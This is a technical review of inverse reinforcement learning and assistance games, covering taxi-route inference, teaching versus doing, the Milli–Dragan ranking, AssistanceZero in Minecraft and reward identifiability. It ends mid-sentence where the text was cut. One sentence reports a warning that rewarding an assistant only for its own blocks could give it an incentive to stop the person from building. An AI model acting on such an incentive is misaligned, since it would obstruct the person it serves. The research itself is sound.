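# Learning people's preferences from work that pays them as they demonstrate it

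## Background on learning from demonstrations that are also real work

In learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, a robot acquires a skill by watching a person perform it. This suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily write down as a program. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that copy the behaviour directly and methods that infer the objective behind it. Inferring the objective is harder, but it allows the robot to pursue that objective in situations the person never demonstrated.

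Some demonstrations are staged. In one project that Osa and his co-authors describe, an expert flew a radio-controlled helicopter through acrobatics so that a computer could learn the manoeuvres. SlashGear's *Viral Video Shows Workers Wearing Cameras That May Be Training AI* describes a newer version, in which people wear cameras to record themselves doing a job as examples for robots. Apart from any fee, such a demonstration matters to the person giving it only because of what the machine learns from it.

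Other demonstrations are ordinary work that somebody records. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, and inferred what the drivers look for in a route. A driver who picks a good route saves time and fuel that day, whether or not anyone learns from the trace. In May 2026, Dar reported in *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs* that workers in Indian factories wear head-mounted cameras while they stitch fabric, assemble electronics or sort products. Hadid and Khandekar (2026) say in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* that the ultimate goal is to train robots to take over the work.

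Someone who stages a demonstration can exaggerate without losing anything, but exaggerating during real work hurts the worker's own results. For example, a taxi driver who takes a bad route to mislead a navigation system loses time and fuel.

### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. An *action* is something the person or robot can do in that state, and it leads to the next state, possibly with some randomness. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

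A *reward* is a number attached to a state, or to a state and an action together, that represents how much the person wants to be in that state or take that action. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so a reward tomorrow counts for a little less than one today. In the taxi study, the states were over 300,000 road segments, and the actions were moves from one segment to the next at intersections. The rewards were negative and reflected some unknown mixture of time, safety, stress, fuel and wear on the car for each stretch of road.

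### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and looks for a policy with a high return. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The main difficulty they identified is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory equally good. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that picks the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives most clearly.

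IRL is no longer limited to small test problems. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a route-preference model with 360 million parameters. Its developers fitted it to 110 million Google Maps trips, which were again real journeys by people who wanted to get somewhere. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

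Apprenticeship learning is the wider task of learning to act from demonstrations, often by inferring a reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. A driver balances following distance, speed, lane choice and many other factors. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could state the right weights for these factors. Copying an expert's exact path would not help either, because the traffic is different every time.

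Their solution uses *features*, the measurable properties of a state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights *w* that the robot does not know. *Feature counts* are the totals of these features along a trajectory. For a taxi trip, Ziebart and his co-authors used 22 features, including the miles of each type of road and the number of left, right and hard turns. The return of a trip is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by its weight, so two trips with the same counts have the same return whatever the weights are.

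Abbeel and Ng turned that observation into an algorithm:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its expected feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε.

A suitable random mixture of the policies in the collection then has expected feature counts μ within ε of the expert's counts μ_E. Provided the weights have length at most 1, the gap in expected return is

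|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The robot therefore does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even though, as Abbeel and Ng note, their algorithm may not recover the true reward. This may be good enough for a robot that serves one person in a familiar setting. It is less adequate when the robot has to weigh one person's wants against another's, because that comparison requires the rewards themselves.

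### People who choose imperfectly

Real drivers do not always take the best route, and a method that assumes perfect choice can fail on the first odd turn. Most current work therefore uses a noisy-choice model, in which better trajectories are more likely but none is impossible:

P(τ) = exp(λR(τ)) / Σ exp(λR(τ′)),

where τ is a trajectory, R(τ) its return, and the sum runs over all the available trajectories τ′. The rationality parameter λ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Take two routes with returns of 3 and 2. At λ = 0 the person tosses a coin. At λ = 1 the better route has a probability of about 73 per cent, at λ = 5 more than 99 per cent, and as λ goes to infinity the choice becomes perfect.

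Ziebart and his co-authors derived this formula from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the drivers' average feature counts, and they chose the one that adds no further preference among routes. They have no separate λ because the size of the reward weights has the same effect. They fitted the model by adjusting the weights until its expected feature counts equalled the observed ones. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The gain is modest, but the data came from real work and were messy.

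Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person chooses perfectly, but the observer can't see part of what each option is worth to them. If those hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look random to the observer and follow exactly the formula above, with λ equal to one divided by the scale of the hidden parts. A low λ can therefore mean that the person is careless or that the observer is poorly informed, and the data alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

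The formula is still an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study how well IRL works when that assumption is wrong. The error central to this report is that the model includes only the return of the demonstration itself, while a person who knows that a robot is watching may also care about what the robot will do next.

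### Two phases and one objective

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave apprenticeship learning a form that makes room for this. They treat it as a game with a *learning phase*, in which the person and the robot take turns acting, and a *deployment phase*, in which the robot acts alone on what it has inferred. Their game is an assistance game: the robot works to maximise the person's reward but does not know at first what that reward is. In the version with several people, the robot only watches during the learning phase. Each person *i* produces a trajectory τᵢ, and the robot then produces a trajectory τᵣ of its own, which depends on everything it saw. The robot aims at social welfare, here the sum of everyone's returns. Each person aims at something narrower, and chooses τᵢ to maximise

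β · Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(τᵣ)].

The first term is the reward the person gets directly from the work. The second is the return the person expects from the robot's later behaviour. The work weight β sets how much the first counts relative to the second.

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, share a garden. Each works in it for one Saturday while a robot watches, and the robot then tends it for a season. Ana prefers vegetables but likes some flowers, and Ben wants only flowers. If Ana spends her Saturday as she pleases, on a bit of both, the day is worth 10 to her and the robot's season is worth 4. If she works only on the vegetable beds, the day is worth 8, but the robot infers that she cares only about vegetables and plants more of them, so the season is worth 7. Let β be the weight she gives her Saturday relative to the season. By pretending, she loses 2β on the Saturday and gains 3 over the season,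 so she will pretend if β is below 1.5 and garden honestly if it is above.

At β = 0 only the robot's season counts, and Ana's Saturday is a staged demonstration. When β is very large, the robot hardly affects her decision, and she gardens as though nobody were watching. The exception is when two ways of spending the Saturday are worth exactly the same to her. No value of β can break that tie, so she can pick the one that steers the robot toward what she wants.

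Under this objective, pay can affect the person's choice only if it varies with what they do. Dar cites reports that some Indian workers receive between 250 and 350 rupees an hour for taking part in recordings. A flat fee like this adds the same amount to every option, so it does not discourage pretence. The objective also uses one reward function, Rᵢ, for both terms, which means that the person values a result equally whether they or the robot produced it. This assumption is natural for a garden, but much less so for a worker who expects the robot to take the job.

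Some of the literature splits the weight differently, with α on the learning phase and 1 − α on the deployment phase. Dividing through by 1 − α leaves the person's choice unchanged and gives β = α/(1 − α). Equal weights (α = 0.5) mean β = 1, and α = 0.9 means β = 9. Ana's turning point of 1.5 corresponds to α = 0.6. The α version comes from Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, who point out that α rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts afterwards. If one week of observed work precedes fifty weeks of similar work by the robot, and the person counts every week equally, β is only 0.02. (Readers who consult the originals should watch the letters: that paper writes β for the rationality parameter, and Rawat and Rust write it for the discount factor.)

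### What it means for a rule to reward honesty

A *mechanism* is the robot's whole procedure for choosing its actions based on what people do. An office thermostat illustrates three terms for the incentives a mechanism creates.

Three colleagues each write down a temperature, and the thermostat is set to the average. One of them wants 21 degrees. If the other two both write 18, honestly writing 21 gives 19 degrees, while writing 27 gives 21. If the others write 20 and 22, honestly writing 21 is best. The best number to write depends on what the others write, so this person has no *dominant strategy*, meaning a strategy at least as good as any other whatever the others do.

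If the thermostat instead uses the middle of the three requests, exaggerating no longer helps. When the others write 18 and 18, a person who wants 21 gets 18 whatever they write. When the others write 18 and 24, that person gets exactly 21 by writing 21. Writing down one's true wish is now a dominant strategy for everyone, provided each person likes the room less the further it is from their favourite temperature. A mechanism is *straightforward* if it gives every participant a dominant strategy, and *incentive-compatible* if acting on their true preferences is in each participant's own interest.

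A rule can be straightforward without making people honest. If the thermostat took the middle request and then added three degrees, everyone's dominant strategy would be to ask for three degrees less than they want. The rule would still be straightforward, but people would not write their true wishes on the slips. A demonstration is honest when the person does the work as they would if there were no robot to influence. Fickinger and colleagues apply the word "straightforward" to a mechanism and its weights together, because with the same robot, people with little at stake in their own work may have reason to pretend, while people with a lot at stake may have reason to behave honestly.

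### Where the question came from

In the 2016 paper, one person and one robot share a goal, so neither has a reason to deceive the other. The person may still work less efficiently in order to teach, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a robot how to make it. In their discussion of related work, they mention a possible extension, "akin to mechanism design", in which the robot would serve a group of people who may have competing objectives.

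Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, two of the four authors, took up that suggestion four years later with Arnaud Fickinger and Simon Zhuang. Their July 2020 paper, written for a workshop on incentives in machine learning, defined the multi-principal assistance game, in which one robot serves several people whose preferences may conflict. It examined how far people are less tempted to mislead the robot when doing so means acting against their own preferences. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) followed in December with a second workshop paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*. A collegial mechanism is one in which people obtain a sufficient part of the reward through their own actions. The December paper contains the objective with β, and its argument rests on the fact that demonstrations gathered "in the field" have consequences for the demonstrator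 that do not depend on the robot. Gibbard's theorem, a result about voting, severely limits what a straightforward mechanism can do when those consequences are given no weight, and Fickinger and colleagues derived values of β above which they claim the limit no longer applies. Both papers are short and describe their problems as fairly simple.

Three questions remain about a person who works while a robot watches. What will the person do, given that the robot will act on what it sees? What can the robot infer about the person's preferences from the result? When is simply doing the work the person's best choice?

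## One person and one robot with the same goal

A person who shares the robot's goal may still gain by teaching it, because a robot that has learned more about what they want will help them more afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used their 2016 game to study when people should teach.

In the game, the person and the robot both see the state of the world and each other's actions. Only the person knows θ, the number or list of numbers that determines the reward function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and the person knows that distribution. After each step, both players receive the same reward, calculated with the true θ. Teaching and learning are not written into the rules, but both can help, because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both players.

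In this game, the robot tries to satisfy the person's tastes without adopting them. After observing someone's mornings, it gets coffee for that person, whereas a robot that simply copied the reward function it inferred would get coffee for itself.

Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected return. Such problems are usually very hard when players have private information. Here θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its current belief about θ. This makes the problem exponentially easier, although it can still be difficult. The solution also assumes that the two players can agree beforehand on how each will act, which the researchers concede is infeasible in reality.

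### What the robot does with its estimate

In the apprenticeship version of the game, the person stops acting once the deployment phase begins, so the robot learns nothing more about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot's best policy is then to maximise reward for the mean value of θ under its belief (their Theorem 2).

For example, suppose a person wants office supplies, and *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. If the robot's belief about θ has mean m, the expected reward of making *p* paperclips and *q* staples is mp + (1 − m)q, regardless of how widely the belief spreads around m. The spread would matter if the robot could still ask a question or watch for another day, because a very uncertain robot would gain more from finding out.

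Suppose next that the person works as an expert, which here means taking the action with the highest immediate reward and ignoring its effect on the robot. The robot's best response is to run ordinary IRL on what it sees and then act on the mean reward it infers. But Theorem 3 shows that in some games, the person should not behave this way if the robot runs IRL.

### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies example proves the theorem. The person acts once, making two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot then acts once, making 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

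An expert with θ below 0.5 makes two staples, and one with θ above 0.5 makes two paperclips. Making one of each is worth exactly 1 whatever θ is, and the better of the other two options is worth more than 1 unless θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects an expert therefore reads one of each as θ = 0.5. The person can work out what follows from each choice:

| Person makes | Robot's mean estimate of θ | Robot makes | Total reward |
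|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is the best choice when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. Take a person with θ = 0.49, who slightly prefers staples. Making two staples would earn 1.02 directly, while making one of each earns 1, a loss of 0.02. But making one of each leads the robot to make 50 of each item, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, a gain of 4.1.

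This behaviour is also stable. If the robot learns that people make one of each throughout this band, its mean estimate is still 0.5 when it sees one of each and about 0.22 when it sees two staples. Its responses do not change, so the person has no reason to change either.

### Better-paid work leaves less room for teaching

In this example, the person's work is worth almost nothing compared with the robot's. The calculation below, which is not from the 2016 paper, extends the example to cases where the person's work is worth more.

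Let the person make *k* times as much, so that the options are 2k staples, k of each, or 2k paperclips, while the robot's options stay the same. This is equivalent to setting the work weight β to k. For a person with θ below 0.5, making k of each costs k(1 − 2θ) in direct reward. The robot's switch from 90 staples to 50 of each is worth 50 − 90(1 − θ) = 90θ − 40. Teaching pays when

k(1 − 2θ) ≤ 90θ − 40, which gives θ ≥ (k + 40)/(2k + 90).

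By symmetry, the upper limit is (k + 50)/(2k + 90), so the band in which the person teaches is 10/(2k + 90) wide.

| k | Person teaches for θ between | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 and 0.556 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.446 and 0.554 | 0.109 |
| 50 | 0.474 and 0.526 | 0.053 |
| 500 | 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.009 |

At k = 0 the demonstration is purely staged, and the band is exactly the range in which 50 of each is the robot's best output. As the work becomes more valuable, fewer people are willing to distort it to teach the robot. The person with θ = 0.49 stops teaching once k exceeds 205. The same effect appeared in the garden example, where a high enough β stopped Ana from pretending to want only vegetables.

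The loss is small in this case. If nobody taught, the robot's output would be worth 67.5 on average, compared with 67.8 if it knew θ. The loss could be larger in a game where the robot's options differed more. Higher pay discourages teaching only when a person gives something up to teach. A person with θ = 0.5 gives up nothing by making one of each, so the band never closes completely.

### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

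With three actions one can check every possibility, but a real task has too many trajectories for that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed an approximate rule for a person who faces an IRL robot. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, so that θ is the list of weights. Let φ(τ) be the feature counts of a trajectory τ, and let φ_θ be the feature counts the robot would expect from somebody with weights θ. The person picks the trajectory that maximises

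φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward from the demonstration itself, and the second is a penalty for showing the robot feature counts that differ from those it associates with the person's true weights. The number η sets how much teaching matters relative to the work, so a higher η corresponds to a lower β. Ideally the penalty would be the reward the robot later loses because its estimate is wrong, but that takes too long to compute, so the formula uses the distance between feature counts instead.

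They tested the rule on a grid where the reward came from either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known location. In the first half of the game, a simulated person steered from the middle of the map while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random place and moved by itself. It inferred the reward using maximum-entropy IRL, the method Ziebart and his co-authors applied to taxi routes. For each of 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, the simulated person gave both an expert demonstration and an instructive one.

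In one example the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is and little else. In the instructive demonstration, the person visits both areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards is much closer to the truth.

Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures:

- the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights, known as its *regret*;
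- the difference between the behaviour implied by the estimated weights and by the true ones;
- the distance between the estimated rewards and the true ones.

On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the paper takes as a sign that 3 features are easier to teach. All three measures concern the robot, and none subtracts what the person lost by taking the detour. The experiment therefore shows that teaching helps the robot, but not whether that benefit outweighs the person's loss.

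A follow-up varied λ, which here describes how reliable the robot expects the person to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value, so a robot that allows for some imperfection is easier to teach. At λ near 0, the robot treats every movement as random and learns nothing. At a very high λ, it expects only optimal trajectories. Many rewards share the same optimal trajectory, which is a general limit on what behaviour can reveal, so the person cannot signal which reward is right.

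### Whether people actually teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded from these results that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly rather than ones that earn the most reward. Their demonstrators were simulated, however. Ho, Littman and colleagues ran two experiments with people, each with 60 participants recruited online (*Showing versus Doing*, 2016).

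In the first experiment, participants moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others had to show a partner which goal held the reward, and their bonus depended only on how well the partner did. The second group's task was a staged demonstration, with β = 0. Both groups could take several routes to the goal, and some routes made the destination clear earlier. On the trials where this difference mattered, the second group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

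The second experiment is closer to real work. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth points. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents a point. Half of them were also told that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's own bonus. A point earned through teaching was therefore worth as much as one earned directly, which corresponds to β = 1.

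The people with a learner visited a greater variety of colours than the other group and stayed on coloured tiles when safe white ones were available. They returned to earlier tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. These loops don't help them reach the goal, but they show an observer that a colour is safe. When Ho and colleagues gave the trajectories to a standard IRL algorithm, it recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing.

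People do teach even while they earn something for the task itself. But the two groups won about the same number of points (p = 0.80), probably because a detour over safe tiles took extra time but lost no points. The experiment did not make people choose between a good lesson and a good result, which is the choice in the office-supplies example, so it did not test whether they would give up a noticeable part of their earnings to teach a robot.

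In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe this kind of demonstration as an addition to an ordinary act, which still serves its usual purpose. It relies on the person and the observer both understanding that the person means to convey something as well as get the job done. A robot may lack that understanding, or may assume the person means to convey something when they don't.

### When the robot is wrong about being taught

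In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared these two mistakes. They call a person *literal* if they simply pursue the objective, and *pedagogic* if they choose actions to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

One of their examples is a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees somebody on the pavement. A literal robot puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pedagogic robot becomes certain that it is forbidden, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If grass is allowed and a literal person happened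 to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot's conclusion is wrong.

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where both players receive the same payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot;
2. pedagogic person, literal robot;
3. literal person, literal robot;
4. literal person, pedagogic robot.

The proof takes three comparisons. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one because it is by definition the best response to that person. With a literal robot, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal person because teaching is by definition an improvement for that robot. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one because it is the best response to that person. A robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught therefore does no better than one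 that wrongly assumes it is not.

They then tested the robots on the coloured-tile data of Ho and colleagues, scoring each on how often it identified the correct reward function. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the difference was not statistically significant.

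Differences between people explain part of the result. Milli and Dragan checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model better described each participant. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the people with a learner. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have come out ahead at 90 per cent, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

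A model that predicts people's demonstrations better does not necessarily infer their objectives better. Milli and Dragan show this with two objectives, A and B, and three possible demonstrations. In their data, A led to demonstration 1 twice and demonstration 2 once, while B led to demonstration 2 twice and demonstration 3 four times. One model gives B's demonstrations their observed frequencies, one third and two thirds. Another swaps these two numbers, so it predicts B's demonstrations less accurately. Only demonstration 2 is ambiguous. When it occurs, the accurate model assigns A and B equal probability, while the inaccurate model assigns B twice the probability of A. The inaccurate model's inference is better, because B was the true objective in two of the three cases where demonstration 2 occurred.

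Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot on other grounds, arguing that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot use four blocks to build either a wide shape or an L. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the L needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

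Suppose that one person in five wants the wide shape and the robot is programmed with this figure. A person who wants the wide shape puts a block at the side. A literal person who wants the L does the same half the time, since the L also needs a side block. A side block therefore raises the literal robot's probability for the wide shape from a fifth to only a third. The L is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, this rules out the wide shape and the robot completes the L with a side block, so a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it either way.

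A pedagogic robot reads a side block as a request for the wide shape and a top block as a request for the L. The person loses nothing by using this code, because either block can be the next step towards an L. From the numbers above, one can work out how often each pairing builds the right shape:

| | Person teaches | Person only does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes teaching | 100% | 60% |
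| Robot assumes no teaching | 80% | 80% |

These figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking, so the two papers do not contradict each other. The pedagogic robot gives everyone a way to get what they want, but it makes more mistakes with people who do not know the code. In this example it does better if more than half of the people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated their results for the block game and did not test them on people. Their main theorem covers games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the person's pay. In such games, higher pay for the work would not make people teach less.

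A fixed assumption about teaching may be unnecessary if the two players can adjust to each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a person and an assistant who repeatedly play the same kind of game, and gives efficient procedures for each to learn a near-optimal policy without central direction. It describes the core of the problem as the tension between actions that inform the assistant and actions that are useful in themselves. However, the guarantee requires both players to follow the procedures, which people may not do.

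### Building a house with an assistant

Until recently, most experiments with assistance games used small grids and around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the video game Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house together from a plan that only the person can see. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with ten block types, counting empty air, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals.

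Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players one point, and each incorrect one loses a point. As the person builds, they complete part of the house and show the assistant what the rest may look like. When the person lays out the edge of a foundation, the assistant digs out the inside. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high, so the person broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant removed the others. The assistant learns while the two are building, so a person's action can score points directly and, within the same minute, lead the assistant to score more.

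The assistant uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of actions, as a chess program does, and uses these estimates to evaluate each one. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together from the score alone, barely helped. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warn that this could be dangerous because it may give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from building.

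Laidlaw and colleagues learned from recordings how people build, so they did not have to choose between modelling a literal person and a pedagogic one. Five people built houses in 18 sessions, working alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player as assistant in the other half. Models of a person who only maximises reward predicted these recordings badly and built much faster than the people did. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation of the recordings with some planning. Working alone, this simulated person needed 245 building actions to finish 90 per cent of a house. With the assistant, it needed 179 actions and finished about 93 per cent, and the assistant contributed roughly a quarter of the house.

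Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in random order alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant that imitated recorded human help, and with an expert human. They did not know which assistant they had. Their average ratings for helpfulness, out of 5, were as follows:

| Assistant | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human help | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
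| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. The study was small, and it measured how much help people received, not whether they changed how they built to teach the assistant. Participants got a $20 gift card whatever they built, so the points did not affect their pay.

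An assistant that has to help while it is still learning must also decide when it knows enough to act. *MindZero* (2026) examines this in a simpler building game, in which a helper watches a person who wants to put two blocks of particular colours together. The helper has little left to do if it waits too long, but if it commits too early to the wrong pair, it has to undo its own work. An assistant that can talk can also ask the user what they meant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the assistance game to assistants based on language models and studies when they should ask. Such an assistant still relies on a model of its user, and to make its tests more realistic, the paper gives it a model that differs from the simulated user it helps.

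## What work reveals about preferences and what it leaves hidden

If people work honestly and know what they want but make no special effort to teach, a robot that can only watch them cannot always recover their rewards, even if it watches forever.

### Perfect choices

Suppose a person chooses every day among three options, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to them, and never makes a mistake. They pick the first option every time. The robot learns that this option is worth at least as much as the other two, and watching for another thousand days teaches it nothing more. It still can't tell whether the second option is almost as good as the first or the worst of the three.

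Some changes to a reward never affect the best behaviour. If three options have rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, adding 1 to each gives 1.6, 1.4 and 1, and multiplying each by 10 gives 6, 4 and 0. The first option is still best in both cases. In a longer task, adding a constant to every step also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, provided the person cannot change how long the task lasts.

A third change, *potential-based shaping*, moves reward between earlier and later steps. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and replace the reward R by

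R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Whatever the person gains on entering a state, they give back on leaving it, so every trajectory from the same starting state s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). For example, a cook gets 10 from serving a dish and nothing from chopping the vegetables. If Φ is 4 once the vegetables are chopped and there is no discounting, the new reward is 4 for chopping and 6 for serving. The cook behaves the same way under both, so the robot cannot tell whether they enjoy chopping.

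Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full range of rewards that fit perfect behaviour. One can give each state any value Ψ(s) and then choose any reward for which

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

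with equality for the best actions and only for those. The inferior actions can fall short by any amount, which is why perfect behaviour reveals so little about them. This result assumes that the person sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. It also assumes that the robot sees what they would do in every state. A driver who never enters a district reveals only that going there is no better than staying out.

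### What mistakes reveal

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more. Suppose the same person follows the noisy-choice formula with λ = 5:

| Option | Reward | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.705 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.259 |
| Third | 0 | 0.035 |

Under this formula, the logarithm of the ratio between two shares equals λ times the difference in reward. For the first two options, ln(0.705/0.259) is about 1, and dividing by λ = 5 gives the true difference of 0.2. For the second and third, ln(0.259/0.035) is about 2, which gives 0.4. Mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so we can work out from their frequencies how much reward each one loses.

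The robot needs to see enough mistakes to estimate the differences well. After 100 choices, its estimate of the 0.2 difference would typically be off by about 0.05. Its estimate of the 0.4 difference would typically be off by about 0.11, because it would have seen the person choose the third option only three or four times. If λ were 50, the person would choose the second option about once in 22,000 times. The robot could still recover the differences in principle, but it might need decades of observation.

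The method also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise do not reveal the size of a preference. Suppose the person picks the best of the three options 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. A robot using the formula with λ = 5 would conclude that both of the others are worth 0.58 less than the best, although the true differences are 0.2 and 0.6.

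Even when the formula is right, behaviour reveals only the product of λ and the differences in reward. Rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 with λ = 5 produce the same choices as rewards of 6, 4 and 0 with λ = 0.5. The first case describes a person with mild preferences who chooses carefully, and the second a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly. To tell them apart, the robot needs to know λ from another source.

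### Rewards now and rewards later

In most work, an action brings some reward at once and also affects what the person can do next. The choice reflects both. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how far an observer can separate them when λ is known. They assume that the person applies the noisy-choice formula at every step to the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. If π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*, the reward must have the form

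f(s, a) = (1/λ) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v(s) is the value of being in state *s*. (The paper writes λ for what is 1/λ here.) The difficulty is that v can be any function at all. For each choice of v, exactly one reward explains the behaviour.

With 100 states and 4 actions in each, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The probabilities of choosing the four actions in a state must add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward. Perfect choices would leave much more undetermined, because they also don't show how much worse each inferior action is.

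A change in the environment can help separate preferences that the original choices combine. Suppose a courier chooses between a riverside road to the north depot and a main road to the south depot. The robot calculates from the courier's choices that the riverside option is worth 3 more overall, but it cannot tell how much of that comes from the road and how much from the depot. Roadworks then swap the destinations, and the riverside option, which now leads to the south depot, is worth only 1 more. The two preferences add up to 3 and differ by 1, so the courier values the riverside road 2 more than the main road and the north depot 1 more than the south depot.

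Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider two environments in which people have the same reward but face different transition probabilities or use different discount factors. Let w and w̃ be functions that assign a number to each state, with the tilde marking the second environment. If the equation

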